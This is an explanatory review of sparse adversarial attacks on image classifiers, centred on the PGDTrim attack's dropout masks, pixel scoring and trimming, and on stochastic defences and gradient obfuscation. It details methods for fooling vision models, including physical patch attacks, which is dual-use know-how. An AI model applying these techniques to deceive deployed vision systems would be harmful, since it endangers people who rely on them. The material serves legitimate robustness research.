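# Dropout Masks in Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks: Scoring Pixels and Smoothing the Loss

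## Gradient attacks, dropout and defences that use randomness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Most methods for making one follow the gradient of the network's loss, which shows how to change each pixel of an image to make the network's answer worse. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step, so that the finished network does not depend too heavily on any single unit. Attackers have also used random masks in their search for adversarial examples, applying them to the image, to their changes to it, or to the network. Some defenders leave dropout running in the finished model, hoping to make its gradients harder for an attacker to use.

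### The loss, its gradient and PGD

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They succeeded with every network and image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

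The loss measures how wrong the network's output is. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to lower it. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, differentiates with respect to the input x, and adjusts x to raise the loss. This gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

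Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. If the loss were a linear function of the input, the best move would be to shift every value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. That single move is the fast gradient sign method. Real losses curve, so the gradient at x is a poor guide to what happens a long step away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

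xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns the image to the allowed set. If each value may change by at most ε, the projection clips any larger change to that limit. The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered image and x. This form of the attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for one particular wrong label.

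In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack restricted to gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from two sets of small images and one kind of limit on the perturbation, and it cannot exclude rare, isolated perturbations that do far more damage. The conjecture also assumes that the gradients are informative, and some defences deliberately make them uninformative.

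PGD needs the network's weights, so it is a white-box attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines white-box access as full access to the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence draws random numbers when it runs, a white-box attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. An attacker without this access can try a transfer attack, which means crafting the perturbation on a model they do have, called a surrogate, in the hope that it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues found early evidence that this can work. Their MNIST network with hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. The rate was only 6.6% in the opposite direction, so transfer was far from reliable, but random noise of larger average size caused no errors in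 either network.

### Dense and sparse perturbations

A perturbation can be limited in several ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Under either limit, the attacker may change every pixel, and PGD usually does, so its perturbations are dense. The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels. An attack with an L0 limit, or pixel budget, produces a sparse perturbation, which may change its few pixels a great deal. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) also contrast dense and sparse perturbations in *SparseFool*. Sparse attacks have had less attention. Cinà, Villani and colleagues observe that most gradient-based attacks use the L2 or L∞ norm.

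Part of the reason is that sparse attacks pose a harder problem. Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, write a sparse perturbation as B⊙δ, where the mask B holds a zero or a one for each pixel and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Once B is fixed, PGD can optimise the selected pixels much as before. Choosing B is harder because its entries can only be zero or one, so a gradient can't guide the choice in small steps. There are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ ways to pick 224 pixels from a 224 by 224 image. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) points out that finding the perturbation with the fewest changed pixels is in general NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Practical attacks therefore look for approximate solutions. Nemcovsky and colleagues propose PGDTrim,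 which starts from a dense perturbation and uses averages over random masks to decide which pixels to keep.

### Dropout in training and at prediction time

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) presented dropout as a remedy for overfitting, in which a large network learns accidental patterns in its training data. For each training example, dropout multiplies the output of every unit in a layer by a random draw that is one with probability q and zero otherwise. The training step uses only the sub-network formed by the units that drew a one. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ such sub-networks, all sharing the same weights. Because any unit may be missing at any step, the others cannot rely too heavily on it.

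During training, a unit with output a that is kept with probability q contributes only qa on average, so a common implementation divides the surviving outputs by q to restore the mean to a. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes this scaling and an older alternative, which leaves outputs unscaled during training and multiplies the weights by q afterwards. With either method, the finished network normally runs without a mask, and a single pass approximates the average prediction of all the sub-networks. This takes little computation, but it is inexact because passing an average signal through a non-linear network does not in general give the average output.

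Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed to keep dropout on at prediction time and to compute the average directly:

ŷ ≈ (1/T) · [ f(x; m₁) + f(x; m₂) + … + f(x; m_T) ]

Each mₜ is a fresh set of masks on the network's units, and f(x; mₜ) is the output of the corresponding sub-network. The method is called Monte Carlo dropout because "Monte Carlo" is the general term for estimating an average from random samples. They were interested in uncertainty, and showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions rather than choosing one. The spread of the T outputs then indicates how unsure the model is. In one experiment, they trained networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and asked for a prediction far outside the data. Standard dropout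 confidently predicted an absurd value. Monte Carlo dropout's prediction was also absurd, but its wide spread showed that the model was unsure.

Researchers soon studied that spread as a possible sign of adversarial inputs. Smith and Gal (2018) did so in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, hypothesising that adversarial images lie far from the training data. They also found regions where dropout misses uncertainty that a full Bayesian treatment should capture. All this work uses the masks to judge a prediction, whereas an attacker who averages over masks has a different purpose and may apply them in a different place.

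### Where an attacker can put the mask

Write f for the network, ℓ for the loss, and E for the average over random masks.

Masking the perturbation gives the expected loss E[ℓ(f(x + B⊙δ), y)]. Each mask B removes a random part of the perturbation δ and leaves the original image x intact, so the average measures how much damage the perturbation still does with parts missing. The masks have no effect when δ is zero.

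A mask on the image gives E[ℓ(f(B⊙(x + δ)), y)] and removes original content along with the perturbation. The loss can then rise just because the object is hard to recognise, even with no perturbation. The average therefore depends on both the strength of the attack and the network's tolerance for missing pixels. One of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined also drops random pixels, then reconstructs them before classification.

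With a mask m on the network's activations, the average loss is E[ℓ(f(x + δ; m), y)]. Each sub-network receives the whole altered image, and the average measures how well one perturbation works across a family of related networks.

Suppose the network and loss together compute a weighted sum of the pixels, where the original image contributes 10 and the perturbation contributes 4, and the keep probability q is one half. Without masks, the loss is 14. Masking only the perturbation gives an average loss of 10 + 2 = 12, and masking the whole perturbed image gives 5 + 2 = 7. Masking the activations, with the usual division by q, leaves the average at 14. Activation masks therefore change nothing on average in a purely linear model, so any systematic effect they have in a real network comes from its non-linearity.

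Only masks on the activations amount to Monte Carlo dropout as Gal and Ghahramani defined it. Masking the perturbation or the image also involves random zeros and an average over samples, but the network stays fixed, so the average does not estimate that network's uncertainty. Nemcovsky and colleagues, who mask the perturbation, use "Bernoulli dropout" and "Monte Carlo samples" as separate terms. Even with masks on the activations, the attack objective above averages losses, whereas Gal and Ghahramani average the network's outputs. If two passes give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged output is 0.5, with a loss of about 0.69, while the average of the two losses is about 1.20. An attacker who averages losses gives more weight to the sub-networks that the perturbation fools badly.

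### Stochastic defences and misleading gradients

A stochastic defence is a model whose output for a fixed input varies from run to run. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, justified one with game theory, arguing that a defender's best strategy against an attacker is generally random. Their method draws activations in each layer with probability proportional to their size, sets those never drawn to zero, and scales up the rest. Large activations survive more often than they would under ordinary dropout, so a defender can add the method to a finished network without retraining. Wang and colleagues more simply left ordinary dropout on at test time, with a rate that balances accuracy against protection. Each of their predictions is like one pass of Monte Carlo dropout, without the averaging.

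Randomness of this kind disturbs PGD. The attack computes the gradient at each step from one sub-network, but the next prediction comes from another. It may then fail even though some perturbations would fool the model most of the time. This is a case of gradient obfuscation, in which a model's gradients become useless or misleading to an attacker while its errors remain. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that such a defence scores better in tests even though successful perturbations still exist.

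Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use "obfuscated gradients" for defences designed in a way that produces this effect, and they distinguish three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values to a few levels, which has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Stochastic gradients vary with the defence's random draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long chains of computation, where repeated multiplication makes the gradients extremely small or extremely large. A single defence can combine several causes. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that defences which inject noise into the network often owe most of their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients.

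The standard answer to random gradients is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for physical objects, which a camera sees from changing angles and in changing light. They optimised the average over many simulated views and printed a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a stochastic defence, the attacker averages over the defence's own random operations. For a random operation t with distribution T, and with the loss as the quantity to raise, EOT uses the identity

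∇ₓ E[ℓ(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ ℓ(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · [ ∇ₓ ℓ(f(t₁(x)), y) + … + ∇ₓ ℓ(f(t_k(x)), y) ]

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so at every step the attacker draws k fresh samples, computes a gradient for each, and moves along their mean. With independent samples, the random error shrinks as 1/√k, so halving it takes four times the computation. When the randomness is inside the network, as with dropout, a random mask on the activations replaces t. Dhillon and colleagues had already described an attacker who averages gradients this way, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later used the approach to break the defence Dhillon's group had proposed.

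### The defender's randomness and the attacker's

EOT and an attack with random masks can look identical in code, since both sample, differentiate and average, but their averages estimate different things. If the defender's model drops units at random, its expected loss on x + δ is an average over those random draws. An attacker who samples from the same distribution is estimating the defender's actual expected loss, and the only error is sampling error, which more samples reduce.

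When the defended model is deterministic and the attacker adds the masks, the attacker wants to raise ℓ(f(x + δ), y), but the attack maximizes E[ℓ(f(x + B⊙δ), y)] or one of the other masked averages. More samples make the estimate of this average more accurate, but they don't bring the average closer to the original loss. The two can even rank perturbations differently. For example, one perturbation might add 1 to the loss only when both of its two pixels are present, while another adds 0.6 with a single pixel. The first does more damage without masks, but with a keep probability of one half, its average contribution is 0.25, against 0.3 for the single pixel, so an attack on the masked average will choose the weaker perturbation.

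The substitute loss may still be useful because it may be smoother and so easier for PGD to maximise, or depend less on the peculiarities of one network. An attacker who must later delete most of the perturbation also has reason to favour pixels that are effective without the others. Testing these claims empirically requires comparing the attack with and without masks, using equal compute. The case for EOT against a stochastic defence is more direct, provided the attacker samples from the right distribution. An attacker who drops units in the wrong layer or at the wrong rate is again optimising a substitute.

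## How the PGDTrim attack uses random masks

Nemcovsky and colleagues published PGDTrim in November 2024 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The attack starts with a perturbation that covers the whole image and deletes pixels from it in stages until it fits the pixel budget. While PGD optimises the perturbation, a new random mask hides part of it at every step, which favours perturbations that still work with pixels missing. Before each deletion, the attack also uses random masks to try 1,000 subsets of the perturbed pixels, and it uses the resulting losses to decide which pixels to keep. Both kinds of mask act only on the perturbation, not on the image.

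### Optimising the perturbation with dropout

Suppose a stage begins with n perturbed pixels and has to end with n′. The attack first runs a version of PGD that Nemcovsky and colleagues call Dropout-PGD. Each step draws a fresh mask D, in which every pixel survives with keep probability q = n′/n, and computes the gradient with that mask in place:

g = ∇_δ ℓ(f(x + D⊙δ), y)

δ ← clip( δ + α · A⊙sign(g) )

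Here A marks the n pixels that the attack may still change, and the clipping keeps every value of x + δ in the valid range from 0 to 1. Nothing else limits the size of a change, so a black pixel can become white. A pixel that D switches off has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and its value stays the same for that step. With a keep probability of one half, each pixel changes in only about 50 of the 100 steps in a round.

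After each step, the routine computes the loss again without the mask, and at the end it returns the perturbation with the highest unmasked loss. The masks therefore affect how the 100 candidates are generated but not how the routine chooses among them. This could work against the purpose of the dropout, because a candidate that does slightly less damage when complete might keep much more of its effect when half of its pixels are removed. Nemcovsky and colleagues did not try choosing the candidate by its masked loss instead.

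PGDTrim sets the keep probability to n′/n so that the dropout imitates the deletion that follows. The match is close but not exact, because Dropout-PGD keeps or drops each pixel independently, so the number kept varies. For example, when the attack is about to go from n = 512 pixels to n′ = 256, a dropout mask keeps 256 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of about 11.

The published pseudocode does not specify whether D also divides the surviving changes by q, as dropout in training usually does. The formula above assumes that it does not. If D did divide by q, a keep probability of one half would double every surviving change during the gradient computation. A pixel with value 0.4 and a change of 0.6 would then reach 1.6, outside the valid range, because the clipping applies only to δ. Rescaling would also make the Dropout-PGD masks less like the masks in the scoring step, described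 next, which do not rescale anything.

### Scoring the pixels and trimming

Once Dropout-PGD has returned a perturbation, the attack draws 1,000 masks that each keep exactly n′ of the n current pixels. It runs the network once for each mask and records the loss. The score of pixel i is its masked average:

sᵢ = (sum of the losses for the masks that keep pixel i) / (number of masks that keep pixel i)

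The loss is positive, so without dividing by the number of masks, a pixel could score well just because it happened to appear in more of them.

For example, suppose the attack has to keep two of a perturbation's four pixels, A to D. There are six possible masks. Say the loss is 3.0 when the attack keeps A and B, 2.0 for A and C, 1.8 for A and D, 1.5 for B and C, 1.3 for B and D, and 0.4 for C and D. The scores are about 2.27 for A, 1.93 for B, 1.30 for C and 1.17 for D, so the attack keeps A and B. With so few masks, it can try them all, and Nemcovsky and colleagues do this whenever 1,000 samples could cover every mask.

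The attack keeps the n′ pixels with the highest scores, sets the change at all the others to zero, and passes the result to the next stage as its starting point. After the last trim, it runs PGD once more on the remaining pixels, without dropout because it has no more pixels to remove.

Scoring needs only forward passes, so the trimming itself would work on a model that has no usable gradient. Dropout-PGD still needs one.

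### The schedule from 50,176 pixels to 224

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. For a budget of 224 pixels, the full schedule is

50,176 → 32,768 → 16,384 → 8,192 → 4,096 → 2,048 → 1,024 → 512 → 256 → 224

Except for the first and last, the pixel counts are powers of two, so most trims delete half the pixels. The keep probability is 32,768/50,176, or about 0.65, for the first trim, 0.5 for the next seven, and 224/256, or 0.875, for the last. Each pixel therefore appears in about 650 of the 1,000 scoring masks at the first trim, 500 at each of the next seven, and 875 at the last.

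Nemcovsky and colleagues illustrate the process with two images. In the first, a standard network labels a bottle as a jellyfish when the perturbation covers the whole image, and still does so when only 224 perturbed pixels remain. In the second, which uses small patches, the wrong label for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) changes from "fountain" to "bubble" to "beetle" as the perturbation shrinks. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success.

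The gradual schedule makes the scores more informative. If the attack went straight from 50,176 pixels to 224, the keep probability would be about 0.0045. A typical pixel would then appear in only four or five of the 1,000 masks, and most pixels would not change at all in 100 steps of Dropout-PGD. Related research also suggests that choosing pixels in one step works badly. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) traced a sudden failure of training on adversarial examples made with a single attack step under L0 limits to poorly chosen pixel locations. They also found that the loss surface was rougher than under other limits, which is one reason smoothing by random masks might help.

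With a gradual schedule, however, a pixel that the attack deletes early cannot return later in the same run. Nemcovsky and colleagues address this by restarting the attack with fewer trims. Each restart produces a different perturbation and can keep pixels that an earlier run deleted at a stage the new run skips. But fewer trims also mean lower keep probabilities, so later restarts rely on noisier scores.

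The PGDTrim experiments list 11 trims, although the schedule for 224 pixels contains only nine. The same formula gives 11 for 32 pixels, the smallest budget in the plots, so 11 is probably the maximum across budgets rather than the number in every run.

### What the scores leave out

Ideally, an attacker would optimise a new perturbation for every possible set of n′ pixels and choose the set with the highest final loss. There are far too many sets for this, so PGDTrim takes two shortcuts. It judges a set by keeping the existing perturbation on those pixels and removing it from the rest, without optimising again. It also ranks pixels individually, although the goal is to find the best set.

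Nemcovsky and colleagues expect these shortcuts to work under three conditions. First, the perturbation should lose little of its effect when unimportant pixels are removed, which is the reason for the dropout. Second, the trim should be small enough that the importance of the surviving pixels hardly changes, which is the reason for the schedule. Third, the damage should come mainly from individually important pixels, not from groups that work only in combination. The algorithm cannot guarantee this last condition, which depends on the image and the network. Dropout may even make such groups harder to find, as in the earlier example of two pixels that do damage only together.

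### Patches and softer forms of dropout

Physical attacks such as stickers need the perturbed pixels to be adjacent. PGDTrimKernel, a version of the attack, therefore divides the pixel budget into patches of a fixed shape. A budget of 224 pixels allows 56 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, or 14 patches of 4 by 4.

The optimisation stays the same, but each scoring mask now keeps randomly placed patches instead of single pixels. To trim, the attack adds up the pixel scores inside every possible patch and selects the patch with the highest total. It then sets the scores inside that patch to zero and repeats the search, so that an overlapping patch gets no credit for pixels it shares with one already selected. (As printed, the pseudocode repeats this once per pixel in the budget, which would select too many patches. The main text makes clear that the number of patches should be the budget divided by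 the patch area.)

Nemcovsky and colleagues presented PGDTrim as the first direct way to optimise the positions and contents of several patches together. Earlier patch attacks fixed the positions and optimised the contents, moved patches with fixed contents, or handled only one patch.

Nemcovsky and colleagues also describe two alternatives to masks of zeros and ones, but give no results for either. Both multiply each pixel's change by a random number instead of keeping or removing it. One draws the numbers from the continuous Bernoulli distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, and the other from a Gaussian. Both keep the mean of the original mask and, where possible, its standard deviation. For example, a mask that keeps each pixel's change with probability one half has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The continuous Bernoulli cannot match both, because with a mean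 of 0.5 it is the uniform distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 0.29. A Gaussian can match both, but about 16% of its numbers are then negative and reverse the change to the pixel during that step.

### Results on ImageNet

The experiments tested the attack on five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three are convolutional networks with ordinary training (Inception v3, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B), and one is a transformer, Swin-B. The fifth is a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained to resist dense adversarial perturbations. Each round of PGD had 100 steps, each trim used 1,000 masks, and the attack had 11 restarts.

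The comparison includes four older sparse attacks:

- PGD_L0, by Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, takes ordinary PGD steps and after each one cuts the perturbation back to the pixel budget.
- SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, replaces the L0 norm with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which is easier to optimise.
- GreedyFool adds pixels until the attack works and then removes those it does not need.
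- Homotopy approaches a sparse solution through a sequence of related, easier problems.

PGDTrim had the highest attack success rate on all five models. It reached 100% with 128 pixels on Inception v3 (about 0.14% of the image) and the standard ResNet-50 (about 0.26%). The robust ResNet-50 took 224 pixels, and PGDTrim's lead over the older attacks was especially large there. GreedyFool came second on all three of these models. When restricted to patches of 2 by 2 pixels, PGDTrim did about as well as GreedyFool, even though GreedyFool could place every pixel freely. With 4 by 4 patches, it did somewhat worse. On the robust network, both patch sizes did much worse than unrestricted PGDTrim.

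Nemcovsky and colleagues plotted most of these success rates as curves and gave few exact figures. They did not report the number of test images or the variation between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. The large differences are clearer, but it is harder to tell how much of them comes from the method and how much from computation.

### The cost of a run

Each step of Dropout-PGD requires two forward passes, one with the mask and one without, and one backward pass to compute the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study that compares sparse attacks, counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which makes each step equivalent to four forward passes. A run with nine trims has ten rounds of PGD, or 1,000 steps, equivalent to 4,000 forward passes. Scoring adds 9,000, for a total of about 13,000. Deciding which pixels to keep therefore takes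 almost 70% of the computation.

With 11 trims, the same calculation gives about 15,800 passes per run. The total for 11 runs depends on how quickly the restarts reduce the number of trims. It is about 97,000 passes per image if each run has one trim fewer than the last, and about 174,000 if every run uses all 11. An implementation could use fewer passes by stopping as soon as it fools the network, but the pseudocode has no such rule.

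Nemcovsky and colleagues ran the older attacks with default settings, without matching their computational budget to PGDTrim's or comparing computation. GreedyFool, SparseFool and Homotopy also look for the smallest successful perturbation for each image, and one run provides their result for every pixel budget. PGDTrim instead optimises separately for each pixel budget and can use all the pixels allowed, which should help it at any given budget.

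PGD_L0 would probably still have trailed PGDTrim with more computation. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gave it 10,000 steps per image on the same robust ResNet-50, and it still left 36.6% of images correctly classified when it could change 50 pixels. Newer attacks left about 8% to 10%. No similar test exists for GreedyFool, the strongest of the older attacks in the PGDTrim experiments, so the unequal budgets could explain more of its gap to PGDTrim.

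### What the experiments do not test

Nemcovsky and colleagues did not run PGDTrim without dropout, so their results show that the whole procedure works, but not that the masks in Dropout-PGD contribute to its success. The gradual trimming, the final round of PGD and the restarts might explain most of it.

They also did not vary the keep probability or the number of scoring masks. The schedule fixes the keep probability, so changing the number of trims would also change the dropout rate, and a fair test would have to separate the two effects. Reducing the number of masks would be a simpler experiment. If 100 masks ranked the pixels as well as 1,000, a run with nine trims would need about 4,900 passes instead of 13,000. Another useful experiment would replace the masked average with a score from a single gradient, which takes almost no extra computation, to test whether sampling improves the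 results enough to justify the added passes.

All five models are deterministic, so the experiments provide no evidence about stochastic defences. If a model used its own random dropout, that randomness would also affect each scoring pass, and the routine could record a perturbation as the best because of one lucky draw.

### PGDTrim and newer sparse attacks

Newer sparse attacks are stronger than the four in that comparison. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) also splits the perturbation into a mask and a set of pixel changes, but it uses gradients to choose the mask. Every pixel has a continuous score, and the pixels with the highest scores form the current mask. The attack adjusts the scores by gradient ascent while it optimises the changes with PGD. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the network still classifies the image correctly, the attack draws new random scores to avoid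 getting stuck.

Sparse-PGD can thus bring back a pixel at any step, whereas PGDTrim can only delete pixels. Sparse-PGD also uses much less computation to get information about pixels, since it needs one backward pass instead of 1,000 forward passes. But a gradient only predicts the effect of a small change, and sparse attacks make large ones. PGDTrim measures the loss with pixels missing, so its scores do not depend on that prediction.

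One variant of Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to update only the selected pixels, and the other updates all of them. Zhong and Liu combined both with Sparse-RS, a black-box attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps only the swaps that help. The resulting ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack, succeeds on an image if any of its member attacks does. They also extended Sparse-PGD to several patches at once, which can be shaped like rows, stars or letters. Two patches of 10 by 10 pixels reduced a standard network's accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 83.0% to 4.6%.

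Another current attack, σ-zero, minimises a smooth approximation of the number of changed values. Like GreedyFool, it looks for a small perturbation instead of keeping to a fixed budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested it alongside Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and a new random search guided by gradients. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Each individual attack had 10,000 steps or queries, and the Sparse-PGD row shows the variant that updates only the selected pixels.

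| Attack | Standard ResNet-50, 50 pixels | Standard ResNet-50, 100 pixels | Robust ResNet-50, 50 pixels | Robust ResNet-50, 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD_L0 | 48.2% | not tested | 36.6% | not tested |
| σ-zero | 5.7% | not tested | 8.1% | not tested |
| Sparse-RS | 5.3% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| Sparse-PGD | 3.7% | 0.3% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| sparse-AutoAttack | 2.6% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 3.7% |

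PGDTrim is not in this comparison or among the attacks that Zhong and Liu tested, and Nemcovsky and colleagues did not test Sparse-PGD or σ-zero. Nemcovsky and colleagues' results on the standard ResNet-50 do not show that PGDTrim is clearly better than the newer attacks. PGDTrim reached 100% success with 128 pixels, while Sparse-PGD left only 0.3% of images correctly classified with 100 pixels. On the robust network, PGDTrim reached 100% success with 224 pixels, more than twice the largest budget in the table.

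The attacks also differ in how many passes they need. Counted the same way, 10,000 steps of Sparse-PGD take 30,000 passes, and sparse-AutoAttack takes at most 70,000 per image. PGDTrim with all its restarts probably takes more than either, while a single run takes about half as many as one run of Sparse-PGD. Nemcovsky and colleagues did not report how well a single run of PGDTrim performs.

*Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* describes another recent attack, which uses one loss function to maximise the damage and minimise the number of changed pixels. The evaluation of *USAD* (2026), a method for detecting adversarial inputs, uses Sparse-PGD with budgets of 10 to 100 pixels to test sparse perturbations. Budgets in that range would also be the most useful for comparing PGDTrim with newer attacks, because with more pixels almost every attack succeeds on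 a standard network.

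## What an average over masks says about one pixel

PGDTrim scores each pixel by the mean loss over the random masks that keep it. Researchers who explain neural network predictions use almost the same score, and game theorists have studied similar quantities for decades. Their results help establish when this score ranks pixels correctly and how many masks to average over.

### The masked average and three other scores

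Let N be the set of n perturbed pixels, and let v(S) be the loss when the attacker keeps the perturbation on a set S of those pixels and removes it from the rest. The masked average of pixel i is

mᵢ⁺ = E[ v(S) | i ∈ S ]

This average includes the damage done by all the other pixels in the masks, so a pixel with no effect still gets a high score if the perturbation as a whole is strong. Only the differences between pixels' scores are informative.

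An attacker could instead score each pixel by multiplying its change by the gradient of the loss at the full perturbation. This score estimates how far the loss would fall if the pixel returned to its original value, and one backward pass gives it for every pixel. The estimate is exact if the loss changes at a constant rate as the pixel returns to that value. If the loss has levelled off near the full change, the gradient and the score are close to zero, even though removing the whole change might lower the loss a lot.

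Removing one pixel and measuring the drop, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), avoids that error. It takes one forward pass per pixel and one for the full perturbation, or 50,177 passes for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. But it tests each pixel only when all the others are present. Suppose two pixels each raise the loss by 2 alone, and also raise it by 2 together. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, although removing both would lower the loss by 2. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, warn that a group of correlated features can all score near zero in this way.

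The Shapley value tests a pixel in sets of every size. Start from the original image and add the perturbed pixels one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of pixel i is the average rise in the loss when pixel i joins:

φᵢ = E[ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

Here P is the set of pixels that come before i in the order. The two overlapping pixels in the example each come first half the time, so each has a value of 1. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 for games with many players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a random coalition. The pixels' values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total damage, which is partly why Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value to the alternatives.

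This property is less useful to an attacker who only needs a ranking. In a random order of 512 pixels, pixel i is as likely to come after 10 others as after 255. If the attack is about to cut 512 pixels to 256, a pixel's performance in sets of 256 matters most, and PGDTrim's masks sample only sets of that size.

### RISE saliency maps

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explains image classifiers with a masked average. It multiplies an image by random masks and records the probability that the network gives to a class. A pixel's importance is the mean probability over the masks that keep it. Because RISE hides parts of the image itself, its map shows where the evidence for the class lies. PGDTrim instead puts the original pixels back and measures how much damage remains.

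To test the maps, Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the class-probability curve, where lower is better. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RISE, which averages over masks, scored 0.108. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from inside the network, scored 0.123, and a sliding window that hides one region at a time scored 0.142. Averaging over masks therefore worked better than hiding single regions, at least for image content, but the experiment did not involve adversarial perturbations.

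RISE masks regions of an image rather than single pixels. It draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, keeps each with probability one half, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it at random. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently because doing so can itself have adversarial effects and because a larger space of possible masks requires more samples. Even so, they used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for the ResNet-50, and some of the maps were still noisy. With 8,000 masks, RISE has about 160 for each cell of the grid, while PGDTrim's second trim has 1,000 masks for 32,768 pixels, or one for every 33 pixels. PGDTrim only has to choose which half to keep, which is easier than drawing an accurate map, but it still has far fewer masks per pixel than RISE has per cell.

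RISE divides each pixel's total by the expected number of masks that keep it, while PGDTrim divides by the actual number. PGDTrim's method gives much more precise scores when the loss is always well above zero. Suppose the loss averages 5 over the masks, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 masks that each keep half the pixels, the standard error of a pixel's score is about 0.022 using the actual count and about 0.16 using the expected count. The error is larger with the expected count because the actual count varies by about 3%.

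### The Banzhaf value

Covert and colleagues observe that the RISE average is closely related to the Banzhaf value. John Banzhaf developed the idea in a 1965 law review article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, to measure voting power. The index depends on how many ways a voter can swing the outcome. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) contrasts it with the Shapley-Shubik index, which depends on the number of orders in which a voter is pivotal.

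For a perturbation, the Banzhaf value of pixel i is the average rise in the loss from adding it to a set of the other pixels, with every set equally likely:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S without i

Now suppose that an independent fair coin decides whether to keep each pixel. Write mᵢ⁻ for the mean loss over the masks that drop pixel i. Because the coins are independent, the other pixels follow the same distribution whether or not the mask keeps pixel i, so

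βᵢ = mᵢ⁺ − mᵢ⁻

The Banzhaf value is thus the mean over masks that keep pixel i minus the mean over masks that drop it. PGDTrim's masks differ slightly from independent coin tosses for each pixel because they keep a fixed number of pixels. A mask that drops pixel i must keep one more of the other pixels, so the difference compares pixel i with an average replacement instead of with nothing.

PGDTrim also ignores the dropped mean, but this hardly affects the ranking. If every pixel has the same keep probability q, the overall mean loss is m = q·mᵢ⁺ + (1 − q)·mᵢ⁻, and therefore

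mᵢ⁺ − mᵢ⁻ = (mᵢ⁺ − m) / (1 − q)

Since m and q are the same for every pixel, the kept mean and the difference rank the pixels in the same order. In a finite sample, some pixels appear in a few more masks than others, so pixels with very close scores can swap ranks.

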